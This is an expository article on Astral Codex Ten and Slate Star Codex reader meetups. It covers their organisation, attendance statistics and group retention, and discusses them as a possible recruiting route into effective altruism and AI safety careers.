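# Slate Star Codex and Astral Codex Ten meetups as a route into effective altruism and AI safety

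## The blog, its readers and the circles they might join

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist in the San Francisco Bay Area, has written one blog under two names: Slate Star Codex (SSC), which he began in February 2013, and Astral Codex Ten (ACX), which replaced it in January 2021. The blog's readers also meet in person, most visibly through Meetups Everywhere, for which Alexander periodically publishes a list of gatherings in many cities. Astral Codex Ten's *Meetups Everywhere Spring 2026* (2026) listed gatherings in more than 180 cities. Some cities have a lasting reader group, meaning one that meets more than once.

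Some members of two overlapping circles, effective altruism (EA) and AI safety, have looked for capable people among the blog's readers. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and argument to decide how to do the most good with money and careers. AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe. When Alexander toured American meetups in 2019, a few effective altruists from the Bay Area came along to talk with attendees and "potentially nudge them into the recruiting pipeline for EA organizations", as Slate Star Codex's *SSC Meetups Everywhere Retrospective* put it. How well such efforts work depends on who the readers are and on what it takes for a reader to change careers.

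### One blog, two names

*What is Astral Codex Ten?* lists the blog's usual subjects as reasoning, science, psychiatry, medicine, ethics, genetics, AI, economics and politics. Many posts are long reviews of a book or of the scientific literature on a single question, and most of Alexander's writing has nothing to do with recruiting anyone. But AI risk comes up often, so a reader who came for the psychiatry will probably encounter arguments about AI eventually. "Meditations on Moloch", an older essay that Alexander recommends to newcomers, describes traps in which each competitor acts in its own interest and all of them end up worse off, and it includes the danger from AI among those traps. In 2025 Alexander, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and others published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop over the next two years.

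Slime Mold Time Mold, in *Meet the Meetups Czar*, puts the blog at about 125,000 subscribers on Substack, the newsletter platform that hosts it. This is at best a rough guide to readership, since some subscribers never open the posts and anyone can read most of them without subscribing. The audience leans towards technology. Alexander wrote in *Statement on New York Times Article* that he had never worked in the tech industry, but that people in it liked the blog because it discussed scientific and technological progress, especially AI.

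The blog changed its name after a dispute over publishing Alexander's surname. "Scott Alexander" is his first and middle name. In June 2020, Alexander (2020) told readers that a *New York Times* technology reporter was planning a mostly positive article and had said it would include his surname. Alexander explained his objection in Astral Codex Ten's *Still Alive*. In the early 2010s, an interviewer for a psychiatry job had found an earlier blog of his and questioned whether a blogger could be a responsible doctor, and he did not get the job. Psychiatrists also tend to think that patients should know little about their therapist's private life. So he deleted the blog, which had 1,557 posts. The posts went back online that July with comments turned off. Alexander then left his job, revealed his surname (Siskind) himself, and started again on Substack as Astral Codex Ten. The newspaper ran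 its article three weeks later.

While the blog was down, readers wrote to Alexander about what it had meant to them. Some lived in poor countries with nothing like a rationalist movement and followed the movement through the blog. Some couples read it together every week. Alexander replied that he owed readers more than they owed him, since he had met most of his friends, and his housemates, through blogging. Readers devoted enough to write to a blogger in trouble aren't typical of subscribers, but their letters show the kind of attachment that might bring someone to a meetup.

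### Rationalists, effective altruists and AI safety

The rationalists are a community that grew up around LessWrong and related blogs. They are interested in reasoning well, and often in AI risk. LessWrong is an online forum that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, founded in 2009 as an offshoot of the group blog Overcoming Bias. Its best-known texts are the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays on how people misjudge evidence and how probability theory can help. The central idea is Bayes' rule. A person starts with some degree of belief in a claim, then raises or lowers it according to how much more or less likely the new evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

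Alexander also wrote for LessWrong and describes his blog as having grown out of that community. He came to it as a reader, and on Astral Codex Ten he recalled his relief, as a new college graduate, at finding a few bloggers who made sense to him, especially Yudkowsky. *Cultivating Gardens*, an essay by a member of the community, argues that Yudkowsky published the Sequences to find people and teach them to reason well, hoping they could work out how to reduce the risks from advanced AI. If that is right, the aim of turning readers into AI safety workers predates both Alexander's blog and its meetups.

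Effective altruism took shape around 2010, largely among philosophers in Oxford. Its adherents compare problems by asking how many lives each one affects, how much others are already doing about it, and how much extra money or labour would help. Some give to charities that hand out malaria nets, some campaign against cages for hens, and some do longtermist work, which aims to improve the long-run future, chiefly by reducing catastrophic risks such as those from AI. The longtermist argument is that most of the people who will ever live may live in the future, so even a small cut in the chance of human extinction could be worth a great deal. Much longtermist work is AI safety work, but some longtermists work on other risks, such as engineered pandemics, and some people work on AI safety for the sake of people alive today, which requires no view about the far future.

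Three effective altruist organisations matter most for what follows:

- 80,000 Hours gives free career advice, and for years has urged readers to consider work on the risks from AI. The name is a rough count of the hours in a working life.
- Rethink Priorities is a research organisation. Among much else, it runs the recurring survey that asks effective altruists how they first heard of the movement.
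- Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is the largest funder in these circles. Most of its money has come from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

The funder's AI grants rest on a view of when AI will transform the world and how likely that is to end badly. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, reported on prizes the funder paid for considerations that might change this view. The contest received 135 entries. One of the two $50,000 first prizes went to a paper arguing that financial markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years, and a third prize went to a paper arguing that AI that learns by imitation probably poses no threat to human survival. The judges did not endorse everything in the winning papers. Still, people can evidently take part in these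 circles, and win money in them, while doubting much of the case for alarm.

Some people use "AI safety" more broadly than others. In a post read aloud on the *Astral Codex Ten Podcast*, Alexander uses it for long-term concerns about alignment and hostile superintelligence, and puts bias and intellectual property under "AI ethics". Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims people intend for it, and superintelligence is AI that far outdoes humans at nearly everything.

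AI safety offers two main kinds of job, in research and in policy. Researchers run experiments on AI models, study how they work internally, test them for dangerous abilities and design ways to catch models that misbehave. Most of them need programming or mathematics, and they work at AI companies, universities and non-profits. Policy workers draft laws and standards, advise officials and campaign, and they are as likely to have studied law or economics as a technical subject. A route that suits the blog's many technical readers may lead to research far more easily than to policy, so whether it leads to each kind of job needs separate evidence.

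The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 under another name, spent many years on the mathematical theory of alignment and more recently turned to persuading governments and the public to halt the race to superintelligence. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 443* included an item on MIRI's plan for a march on Washington, which asks people to commit only if 100,000 sign up. In the next item, Alexander invited students at more than thirty American universities to start AI safety groups, joking about "our conspiracy" and its tentacles. His open recruitment in writing makes it harder to credit the meetups with bringing people into AI safety, because attendees have often read the same appeals at home.

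The circles share founders, funders and many members. Yudkowsky helped found both LessWrong and MIRI, and Open Philanthropy has made grants to MIRI, 80,000 Hours and Rethink Priorities. But plenty of people belong to only one circle. A rationalist may give nothing to charity, an effective altruist may spend a whole career on malaria, and an AI safety researcher may have entered the field through a computer science department without ever reading LessWrong. The number of people the blog led to effective altruism therefore can't be used as an estimate of how many it led to AI safety.

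### From reading to a job

A recruitment route is a series of steps by which readers come to join a movement or take up a career. For the blog's readers, the longest version would go roughly like this:

1. Reading the blog, including at least some of what it has on AI or on doing good.
2. Attending a meetup once. Many readers are vaguely interested but do not try one until he makes "a big deal about it on the blog", Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Spring Meetups Everywhere 2026* (2026).
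3. Returning. By Alexander's account, some of those who try a meetup find that they love it and start going regularly. The share of first-time attendees who come back is the group's retention.
4. Meeting people already in the field, who can describe the work, mention an opening or look over an application.
5. Taking a course or workshop, perhaps a few weeks of online reading and discussion, or a few days in one place.
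6. Changing jobs, or choosing a first job or a degree with such work in mind.

Hardly anyone has to take all six, or take them in that order. *Cultivating Gardens* describes how its author found the community in 2016 through a friend who sent a link to an SSC post and talked about LessWrong, so in that case knowing someone came before reading. At the 2019 meetup in Fairbanks, Alaska, one man who had never read the blog came to get an autograph for his brother. A software engineer might read Alexander for ten years and then apply for a job in AI safety without having met another reader. The order can also be reversed, as when someone who already works in AI safety moves to a city where they know nobody and goes to a meetup for company. A survey would record that person as an attendee with an AI safety career, even though the meetup played no part in the career.

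Evidence about one step is not by itself evidence about the next. After the 2019 round of meetups, organisers reported that 339 people had signed up to mailing lists for future ones. Alexander wrote on Slate Star Codex that the implied growth was implausibly large and that he did not know how many of those people would start to attend regularly. Signing up takes much less effort than coming back every month. A poor result at one step also does not rule out a good one later. A reader who comes once, dislikes the small talk and stays away may still have met the researcher who later offers them a job.

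The blog's readers could make up a large share of the AI safety field even if very few readers work in it. Suppose that 1,000 people worked in AI safety and half of them read the blog (both numbers are invented). Those 500 people would be only 0.4% of the blog's 125,000 subscribers. Either percentage could mislead on its own, and neither shows what would have happened to those 500 without the blog. Some would have found the same arguments on LessWrong or heard them from a friend. Measuring what meetups add would require comparing readers who attended with similar readers who didn't, and the people who choose to attend are probably keener to begin with.

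People disagree about what the meetups are for, despite the lack of firm numbers. Some effective altruists would deliberately recruit at them, because it is hard to find another gathering of people who already like careful argument and have often read about AI risk. Others want the meetups left as social events. Alexander leaned that way in his 2026 call for organisers on Astral Codex Ten, where he described groups devoted to activism as "not really appropriate" for his purpose. Still others distrust the meetups as a source of recruits because they attract a narrow group, too much like the people already in effective altruism and AI safety.

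## How Meetups Everywhere works and how large it has been

Alexander now announces Meetups Everywhere every spring and autumn. Volunteers choose a time and place in their own city, and he lists all the meetups in a single post. Some are the regular meetings of reader groups that meet every month, while others are the only meetup their city will have that year. At a few, nobody comes except the host.

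He does so because many curious readers wait for an announcement. Readers in the same city usually can't find one another. According to *SlateStarCodex Meetups Everywhere*, an analysis of the 2017 round, organisers struggle to know where to look for members even when dozens of interested people must live nearby. Each reader's decision to attend also depends on whether others will. One commenter on Slate Star Codex called the fear of turning up to a meetup of one or two people a self-fulfilling prophecy. If every reader in a city hears about the same date at once, each has some reason to expect company.

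### One round, step by step

For spring 2026, volunteers had until 26 March to fill out an online form with a date, time, place and email address, and to answer a few questions about how keen they were. Alexander deliberately kept the bar low. He told readers on Astral Codex Ten that anyone who could fill in the form and then show up had the minimum skill, and that he would rather have an unenthusiastic host than none. In Astral Codex Ten's *Fall Meetups Everywhere*, apparently the call for autumn 2025, he also warned of a bystander effect in big cities, where people sometimes assume that another reader will volunteer, and then wish there were a meetup once the list is out. Readers could check a public spreadsheet to see which cities already had a volunteer.

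Alexander advertises one meetup per city. If several people in a city volunteer, he or Skyler, the "Meetups Czar" who coordinates the rounds, chooses between them. The choice depends partly on how keen the volunteers are, and existing reader groups will probably get priority. In a city without a group, Alexander favours a volunteer who might start one. LessWrong and effective altruist groups can apply, but he may choose a meetup specifically for the blog's readers instead.

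Skyler also often keeps only one meetup within 30 to 60 minutes' travel, because he wants one big gathering rather than several small ones. He explained this in the comments on Astral Codex Ten, replying to a reader who found the London meetup well organised but overwhelming and asked about a smaller one in the southern suburbs. Skyler first suggested standing up at the big meetup and asking who would like to meet closer to home, but he was willing to list a second meetup if locals thought people wouldn't make the trip. He applies the rule loosely, and the spring 2026 list had separate meetups in Manhattan and Brooklyn and five in the San Francisco Bay Area.

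Hosts could choose any day from 1 April to 31 May. Alexander recommended mid-April or early May, so that people would have time to make plans but wouldn't forget. The Berkeley meetup was instead scheduled for 10 June, just after a rationalist gathering called Less.Online, so that visitors from out of town could attend.

The list came out around the end of March. Each entry on Astral Codex Ten gives a contact, a time, a place and usually map coordinates, often with a link to the local group's chat or mailing list. LessWrong staff create an event page for every host who hasn't made one, and the events go on a map on LessWrong's community page. Corrections continue after the list is published. The Moscow host had entered the wrong month, and the Mumbai host moved the date shortly after the post went up. Skyler told one host on Astral Codex Ten that he could get the post edited but couldn't change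 the email already sent to subscribers, so a reader who relies on the email may turn up on the wrong day.

Running a meetup costs very little. The host needs a sign reading "ACX Meetup" and somewhere to sit. Skyler reimburses hosts for name tags, food and drink, although he was slower to pay in 2026 than in 2025. Some hosts spend their own money. The host in Jos, Nigeria, offered to pay everyone's entry fee to the wildlife park where the group was meeting.

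At most meetups people just talk. Alexander advises hosts against compulsory activities such as slide presentations, and suggests a few conversation starters, such as how many feet of giraffe neck there are in the world. In 2019 he noticed that tables and chairs ruined large meetups, because everyone sat down and talked only to the three or four people nearest them. He started chasing people away from the picnic tables so they would mill about.

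The meetups have no set programme, so how much people hear about effective altruism or AI safety depends mostly on the city. The Copenhagen host chose existential risk from AI as the theme for the spring 2026 meetup but welcomed any other topic. The Edinburgh group planned to discuss three essays on the dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic. In Timișoara, Romania, the sign on the table was to read "ACX-EA". The host in Hobart, Tasmania, hoped to combine the meetup with the local effective altruism group, which had grown out of a spring meetup. Most of the other hosts gave no theme, and many wrote mainly about practical details such as parking and food.

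### The sentence that tells hesitant readers to come

In 2019 Alexander added a sentence to the meetup descriptions urging readers to come even if they felt awkward, weren't typical readers, or worried that nobody would like them. On his tour of American meetups that autumn, person after person told him that this sentence was the only reason they had come. He wrote on Slate Star Codex that anyone planning any meetup should consider adding a similar sentence, as long as it was true.

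The current version of the invitation begins "If you're reading this, you're invited." It then reassures people who are new to the blog, who differ demographically from the average reader, or who "hate ACX and everything it stands for". Local hosts often copy it into their own announcements, as Milli (2026) did for Berlin in *ACX Spring Meetups Everywhere 2026*. The Stockholm host used wording close to the 2019 version and added that being a little nervous was more normal than not.

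Alexander's evidence comes entirely from people who came and then told him about it. He had no way of hearing from readers who saw the same sentence and stayed at home, and he didn't leave it out in some cities to compare. Those readers might resemble a commenter on the spring 2026 call for organisers, who hoped to work up the courage for a meetup "one of these years" and listed fears including looking stupid, being poor by the standards of the blog's readers, and finding the community less pleasant in person than online. Several others replied that it would be fine. Still, so many people volunteered the same explanation in 2019 that the sentence very likely brought in at least some of them, and it is easy to include.

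### Turnout in 2017 and 2019

The 2017 round began with a survey asking readers whether they would be interested in a meetup in their city. The original list included the 69 cities where at least ten people were interested. Nine of those cities never held a meetup, but five others did, so meetups took place in 65 cities in 16 countries between 4 April and 20 May. Organisers in 43 cities reported back, and their meetups drew between three and about fifty people, with a mean of 16.7.

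*SlateStarCodex Meetups Everywhere* reports that about half of the people who had expressed interest turned up, twice what Alexander had expected. The share ranged from 12% to 100% across cities, but the median was 45%, so a few great successes weren't pulling up the average. Existing rationalist or LessWrong groups hosted roughly a fifth of the meetups. Some of these groups gained as many as 20 new people from the announcement, and others gained none.

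By 2019 Alexander was collecting details of existing groups and asking for volunteers wherever there wasn't one. Organisers planned 111 meetups for that autumn, and 81 of them confirmed that theirs had happened. Those 81 meetups drew 1,476 people. Boston had 140, New York 120 and Berkeley 105, together about a quarter of the total. About twenty meetups had five people or fewer and about thirty more had between five and ten, so the typical meetup had fewer than ten people, although the mean was 18.

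Nobody was good at predicting attendance. The Boston organisers set up a prediction market, in which people bet on how many would come, but it was off by a factor of two. Reported attendance was zero in Montreal and one in Medellín, Colombia. The Medellín host wrote in the comments that they had expected nobody, taken a book to a coffee shop and had a great time. A couple of weeks later another reader in the city got in touch, and the two got on well.

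Alexander also compared each city's turnout with the average attendance at its earlier meetups. Turnout was about 2.3 times that average overall, 6.1 times in the cities he visited, and 1.6 times elsewhere. If the announcement alone would have had the same effect everywhere, his presence nearly quadrupled turnout.

These ratios are rough because many organisers had only a vague idea of their usual attendance, and many cities had no regular group to compare with. Alexander also deliberately went to the biggest meetups. Comparing each city with its own past removes some of that bias, but a large city probably has more readers who have never been to a meetup and might come to see him. Even so, hosts' poor memories can't easily explain the gap between 6.1 and 1.6. The people who recruited for effective altruism on that tour therefore met crowds that an ordinary meetup would not have drawn.

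The figure of 1.6 is the better guide to most meetups today, because Alexander no longer tours on that scale. For spring 2026 he provisionally planned to attend only the Berkeley and Zagreb meetups. The figure also gives some support to his reason for the rounds, since 60% more people than usual is a clear gain from a post that takes a minute to check. Hosts evidently still expect this increase. Milli told Berlin readers to expect a big meetup of 25 to 50 people because the blog had listed it.

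### The missing year, and two rounds a year

There seems to have been no round in 2020. The pandemic had made gatherings difficult, and Alexander was between blogs for the second half of the year. He hesitated in 2021 as well. In Astral Codex Ten's *(Outdoor, Careful) Meetups Everywhere 2021* (2021), he explained that he was going ahead partly because 97% of his American readers were vaccinated, according to recent surveys. He planned to ask that only vaccinated people attend, and he recommended against meetups in Australia for the time being.

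In Astral Codex Ten's *Meetups Everywhere 2021* (2021), Alexander reported that more people had volunteered than before the pandemic, arranging meetups in 170 cities, including Lusk, Wyoming (population 1,526). He planned to attend about 15, mostly in Europe because he had focused on the United States the time before. When he heard that someone at the Salt Lake City meetup might have had Covid, he put an alert at the top of the post.

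In 2021 Alexander still described the rounds as annual. They probably became twice-yearly in 2022, because *Riga*, a page in an index of the blog's posts, lists one from that April titled "Spring Meetups In Seventy Cities". In Astral Codex Ten's *Meetups Everywhere Fall 2024* (2024), he told readers that he promoted meetups twice a year.

Two people have coordinated the rounds. Mingyuan was the official meetup coordinator in 2019, ran the survey that produced that year's attendance figures, and had become "ACX Meetup Czar" by 2021. Skyler, from the Boston group, took over in January 2023, according to the same index's page on *Skyler*. He helps choose hosts, checks the forms they send in, answers their questions, reimburses them for snacks and records attendance.

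The number of planned meetups rose from 111 in 2019 to 170 in 2021, but the number of cities has grown slowly since then. Alexander counted 171 cities in Astral Codex Ten's *Meetups Everywhere 2024* (2024), one more than in 2021. He wrote "over a hundred and eighty" in Astral Codex Ten's *Meetups Everywhere 2025* (2025) and again the next spring.

The spring 2026 post, as it stood in early April, in fact had 194 separate meetups under 54 country headings:

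| Region | Meetups |
|---|---|
| North and Central America | 81 |
| Europe | 73 |
| Asia-Pacific | 27 |
| Africa and the Middle East | 7 |
| South America | 6 |

Of the 194 meetups on the list, 70 were in the United States, and just over half were in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand or Ireland. Germany had the second most, with 14. Only five were in the Bay Area, where many of the people and organisations in AI safety are. Nearly all the meetups are therefore in places where an interested reader is less likely to run into someone who works in the field.

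These totals count people willing to host rather than meetups that took place. The Baghdad host had tried several times without anyone coming, and would go in 2026 only if somebody got in touch first, as would the Oklahoma City host. The Beijing host had never organised a meetup before and didn't know whether the city had any readers. In 2017 a city needed ten interested people to get on the original list, and now it needs one volunteer. That probably explains some of the growth, so the number of people may not have risen as much as the number of cities.

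### How missing reports distort the averages

In both 2017 and 2019, roughly a third or a quarter of organisers never reported. The published averages may therefore be too high, since organisers whose meetups drew few or no people had less reason to fill in a survey. *SlateStarCodex Meetups Everywhere* includes the same suspicion that the missing data came from the less successful meetups.

Counting meetups without reports as zeros gives a lower bound on mean attendance. The 43 reports from 2017 total about 718 people, so including the other 22 meetups lowers the mean from 16.7 to 11. For 2019, dividing 1,476 people by 111 meetups instead of 81 lowers the mean from 18.2 to 13.3. The true 2017 mean is almost certainly above the lower figure, because those 22 meetups did take place and somebody must have attended. The 2019 mean is harder to estimate, since some of the 30 meetups without reports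 may never have happened. Those should be left out of an average for actual meetups but counted as zeros in an average per listing. Some poor turnouts were reported, including zero people in Montreal and one in Medellín in 2019.

Skyler's record of later attendance, which organisers can look up by city, has the same problem. A blank can mean that a city held no meetup or that the host never sent in a number. Attendance in one spring round, apparently that of 2025, ranged from a lone organiser to about two hundred people. The largest meetups were in big American cities and the smallest were in countries where English is not the main language.

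Past attendance figures also affect who volunteers to host. One reader wondered in a comment on Astral Codex Ten whether to host a meetup near Texas A&M University, but was inclined to go to Austin instead. Austin had drawn 60 people, while Houston had drawn three and two Midwestern university towns had drawn two each. Skyler publishes the figures partly to forewarn such hosts, but they may also deter someone in a town where the last meetup failed only because few people heard about it. He doesn't treat an old figure as final, and thinks the best way to find out whether a city has readers who will come is for someone to volunteer and try.

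If the 194 meetups of spring 2026 averaged between 13.3 and 18.2 people, as in 2019, about 2,600 to 3,500 people attended. That would be 2% to 3% of the blog's roughly 125,000 subscribers, though some attendees don't subscribe. This rough guess may well be too high, because the 2019 averages include the crowds who came to see Alexander, and many of the cities that have joined since are small.

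## How reader groups outside the Bay Area start and last

Some reader groups outside the Bay Area began as meetups for readers of LessWrong or Overcoming Bias, and took in Alexander's readers once he started advertising meetups. Others began when one reader volunteered to host and enough people came to justify a second meetup. Existing groups hosted only about a fifth of the spring 2017 meetups, so most hosts probably had no regulars to rely on.

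Volunteers sometimes need little encouragement to organize a meetup. Early in 2026, a reader in Nashville asked in the comments on Astral Codex Ten whether anyone in the city would come to one. The reader suspected that nobody there read the blog except two friends. After one reply, the reader promised to fill in the form, picked a spot at Vanderbilt University and began planning the catering.

The origin of a group affects whom a newcomer meets there. Regulars of an old LessWrong group have often talked about AI risk for years, unlike many of the blog's readers. According to *SlateStarCodex Meetups Everywhere*, half of respondents to the blog's 2017 survey said they did not identify with LessWrong, and 54% did not identify with effective altruism. One organiser that year worried that rationalists with a shared background would outnumber other readers and put newcomers off.

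Keeping the groups separate would avoid this, but it takes a lot of people. Skyler Crossman, who coordinates the rounds, also runs meetups in Boston. Crossman's *Feedback and. . . oops, it's time to overthrow the organizers* (2024) listed separate mailing lists, Facebook groups and calendars for readers of the blog and readers of LessWrong, plus a link for anyone interested in effective altruism. In Sofia, where a handful of people attend, Sofia ACX (2025) advertised one monthly meetup to all three audiences.

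### Groups with LessWrong roots

New York has the oldest rationalist group, according to LessWrong's *Meetups & Local Communities*. LessWrong Wiki's *NYC meetup group* (2018) traces it to a meetup on 24 April 2009, almost four years before Slate Star Codex began. The economist Robin Hanson, who wrote for Overcoming Bias, organised it while in town for a conference on prediction markets. About 15 people came that night and agreed to meet regularly. At first they improvised times and places. In August, the organiser Jasen Murray promised to be at a set place for at least two hours twice a month, and several people liked him enough to come every time, which made the meetup regular.

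When Murray moved away in April 2010, Will Ryan took over, made the meetups weekly and moved most of them from a diner to a private home. The group also banned long discussions of advanced AI and concentrated on members' practical problems. For a time, then, one of the most successful early groups avoided the subject that would most interest an AI safety recruiter. The ban had evidently lapsed by March 2018, when the Tuesday topics included how to design AI agents that people can safely interrupt. Between 7 and 15 people came each week in late 2017, compared with 120 when Alexander visited in 2019. New York was still on the Meetups Everywhere list in spring 2026.

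Most of the Los Angeles group's core members left in late 2015 and early 2016 to work with MIRI, and for a long time almost nobody came to its meetups. *One-Year Anniversary Retrospective* (RobertM, 2018) describes restarting the group with the 2017 round of meetups, which served as a Schelling point, a choice that people can converge on without conferring because each expects the others to make it. Between 22 and 24 people came, about ten of them old regulars.

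A year later the group had met for 52 weeks in a row, in a wine bar in a shopping mall, usually with eight to ten people. It was still going in October 2025, by then at somebody's home. The schedule in *LA Rationality Meetup (Wednesday, October 1st 2025)* (2025) has 40 minutes of chat, half an hour for a "Surprise of the Week", an hour and a half on a reading, and nearly two hours of hanging out.

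In Berlin, readers who enjoy the big spring meetup can go on to several other events. *LessWrong Rationality Meetup Berlin* describes a reading group on the Sequences, regular meetups for local effective altruists, and a yearly three-day gathering of European rationalists, which expected more than 250 people in 2026. The effective altruist meetups often have short talks and are meant to help people get involved in the movement's projects. Berlin's meetups seem well placed to lead blog readers to effective altruism because both kinds of meetup happen in the same city. But there is no count of how many people go on from the spring meetup to the other events.

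### Groups that one reader started

Kitchener-Waterloo, a pair of university cities in Ontario, has had meetups since 2019 and has called them explicitly rationalist since 2022. *Meetups Notes (Q1 2025)*, by the organiser, jenn (2025), describes each meetup that winter. More than 20 people came to discuss the ethics of sexual desire, most without saying beforehand that they were coming. The New Year's meetup had three discussion groups of five or six people, including many newcomers. Very few people came to the meetup on researching microplastics.

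Kitchener-Waterloo Rationality meets every week, and its *ACX Meetups Everywhere Spring 2026* (2026) gives the usual turnout for the twice-yearly rounds as 8 to 15 people. A popular topic can draw more people there than Alexander's announcement does. The local effective altruism group has dissolved, so local readers who want to talk about effective altruism now depend on the rationalist group, where jenn tries to hold one meetup a month on effective altruist themes.

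Sofia's group began with the 2021 round. *Sofia, Bulgaria ACX Meetup 1* (Anastasia, 2021) announced the first follow-up for 30 October, and one attendee wrote that it had been really good. The group now holds a monthly "Serious Meetup" to discuss a blog post, a story or a book, and sometimes goes out for dinner or a walk. Sofia ACX puts the usual attendance at six to eight people out of a pool of 13, while the September 2025 announcement puts it at four to eight. *Sofia Bulgaria ACX Spring Schelling 2026* (2026) invited readers to a park for that spring's round, so the group has lasted more than four years while staying small.

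Other volunteers had less luck. Only one person joined the Medellín host after the 2019 round. In Bloomington, Indiana, nobody came to a reader's meetup. Skyler replied that, unless the data was wrong, six people had attended a Bloomington meetup in 2021. Bloomington is a university town, so those six may have moved away. Another reader wrote on Astral Codex Ten about hosting a meetup in a town of 1,500. The only guests were the host's wife and a man from 400 miles away. It was a good experience, but the host hasn't held another.

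A group in a thinly populated area can survive by meeting in several towns. *West Palm Beach, USA—ACX Spring Schelling 2026* (2026) lists the host as a South Florida group that also meets in Boca Raton, Delray Beach and other towns. Groups also come back after long breaks, so a failed meetup or even a missing year doesn't prove that a city's group is finished. Cape Town had an SSC group before the pandemic, and it was restarting when Astral Codex Ten's *Meetups Everywhere 2022* (2022) listed it, with a second date already set for October.

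### How many newcomers return

After the 2017 round of meetups, almost every organiser reported that people wanted to meet again, but few had concrete plans. Of the 43 cities that sent in reports, 25 (58%) had at least tentative plans. If none of the other 22 cities had any, the share across all 65 was 38%.

Few groups recorded how many newcomers came back. Only two established groups in the 2017 analysis had data on follow-up meetings, and at most 17% of their new members came to the next one. The Los Angeles figures are similar. At least 12 newcomers came to the restart and two became regulars, and RobertM thought perhaps 15% to 20% of new members became regulars over the year. These results may not be independent, because Los Angeles had an existing group that took part in the 2017 round and could be one of the two with follow-up data. The numbers are also so small that, with 12 newcomers,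 one person more or less changes the rate by about eight percentage points.

Counting only the next meeting also misses people who return later. In Los Angeles, a few newcomers who didn't become regulars came at least once more. The share who ever return is therefore probably higher than 17%, though few newcomers seem to become regulars. People might return more often to groups made up entirely of strangers, since nobody has to join an existing circle of friends, or less often, since there may be no next meeting.

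For 2019, the only evidence is mailing-list sign-ups, which Alexander had suggested organisers collect on a sheet. According to Slate Star Codex, new names at the 40 meetups with usable data averaged 77% of the groups' usual attendance. The average was 170% where Alexander visited and 58% elsewhere. The total of 339 names excludes an unknown number of people who gave their email addresses without a formal sheet.

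Signing up takes little effort, so it is weak evidence that someone will return. Some people sign because the sheet reaches them, or because they might like to come one day. Many who signed on the tour had presumably come to see Alexander, who wouldn't be at the next meetup. If 17% of the 339 had returned, that would be about 58 people, or one or two per group if all the names came from those 40 meetups. The real number could be higher, since people who sign are probably keener than other newcomers. Alexander hoped to ask organisers the following year how many had stayed, but there seems to have been no 2020 round.

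Even one or two new regulars matter to a small group. A group of ten that held two rounds a year and gained two regulars from each would double in two and a half years if nobody left. In practice people do leave, and many of the new regulars only replace them. Distance also limits growth. Nearly all the new regulars in Los Angeles lived close to the wine bar, so readers across the city had little chance to become regulars, though some might have if the venue had been nearer.

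### What organisers think keeps a group going

Most of the advice comes from people whose groups survived. People whose groups ended after two meetings are less likely to write about them, so it is hard to tell whether the failed groups did anything differently.

Organisers often stress reliability. Murray's promise meant that anyone who came to a meetup in New York would find at least one person there. RobertM attended all 52 meetups in the first year after the restart, and attendance never fell below four, even near a major holiday. RobertM thought that knowing enough people would be there motivated both regulars and newcomers.

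Organisers and readers disagree about how often groups should meet. One commenter on Slate Star Codex said that a group grew quickly after going from one meetup a week to two, partly because people who couldn't make one could come to the other. But an organiser in the 2017 round feared that frequent meetups would attract mostly hardcore fans, who would form a community that outsiders found less welcoming. A reader on Astral Codex Ten told a would-be host that even monthly meetups are probably a big stretch for most people, but that meeting at every round is very doable. The Kitchener-Waterloo group meets weekly and recommends the rounds to anyone who wants only one or two events a year.

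Many groups set a topic or a reading. RobertM found that having a topic helped even when people spent little time on it. In Stockholm, people discuss a well-known rationalist article for a few minutes, agree that it is wise and move on. The host of a group in the southern Bay Area never sets a topic and would be less keen on a meetup that had one.

The organiser in Kitchener-Waterloo, jenn, is much stricter. In *Do not accommodate people who don't do the readings*, a post from December 2025, jenn argues that organisers should expect everyone except first-time visitors to have read the text. If too many people come unprepared, the discussion has to accommodate them, which punishes those who did the reading and gives them less reason to do it next time. This is mainly a problem in groups of under about 15, because a larger group will have enough prepared people to talk to one another.

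But readings probably suit regulars better than newcomers. The New Year's meetup in Kitchener-Waterloo, which needed little background knowledge, drew many people who had come at most twice before. A session on the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly roundup of AI news, was harder because some members followed AI closely and others hardly read him. A group that discusses AI every week might prepare its regulars well for AI safety work but lose many people who could have become regulars.

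Friendship outside the meetups may matter as much as the programme. After the Los Angeles group restarted, people came mainly to spend time with others who found the topic interesting, and they began throwing parties and travelling together. RobertM lists this socialising among the reasons the group lasted, though it may also be a result of people already liking the group.

A group also needs someone to take over from its organiser. Crossman thinks groups most often die when the main organisers get busy and nobody else knows how to run a meetup or feels confident enough to try. In August 2024 he set aside part of a Boston meetup for people who hadn't run one in the past year. They were to plan a future meetup while he and other recent organisers only answered questions. In Los Angeles, RobertM had looked for someone to share the organising and found nobody.

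Burnout is the worst danger, according to jenn, who thinks a city is better off with mildly bad meetups indefinitely than with excellent ones that soon stop. After running several weekend gatherings, jenn decided to stop arranging places for people to sleep. In the same post, jenn recommends asking attendees to let in latecomers, clean up, or host a session on something they know well. This saves the organiser work and may reveal who could run the group later.

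### Shared houses

On his 2019 tour, Alexander noticed that cities with rationalist group houses, where several members live together, had much closer communities than cities with only a good meetup group. In one city, people mourned the loss of their main house and talked about what they could no longer do. Many meetups felt rather superficial to him by comparison. People talked about their jobs or favourite posts and went home, though he and many of them enjoyed it.

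Houses may not be the cause, because people who are already close friends are more likely to rent a house together. Alexander wondered whether only places like the Bay Area and Seattle had enough interested people. A commenter with organising experience suspected that group houses work where rents are very high, since elsewhere people with money can afford the privacy of their own place. Someone considering a career in AI safety could still learn far more from a housemate in the field than from a few minutes' talk in a park. A person who credits "the community" with a career change may therefore be thinking mostly of the people they lived with.

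A group can get some of the same benefits from meeting in a home. When New York's meetups moved from the diner to a home, members no longer had to put up with loud crowds or order food. The Los Angeles group also ended up in a home, after meeting in the wine bar, which had loud music and sometimes lost much of its seating to other events.

### Departures for the Bay Area

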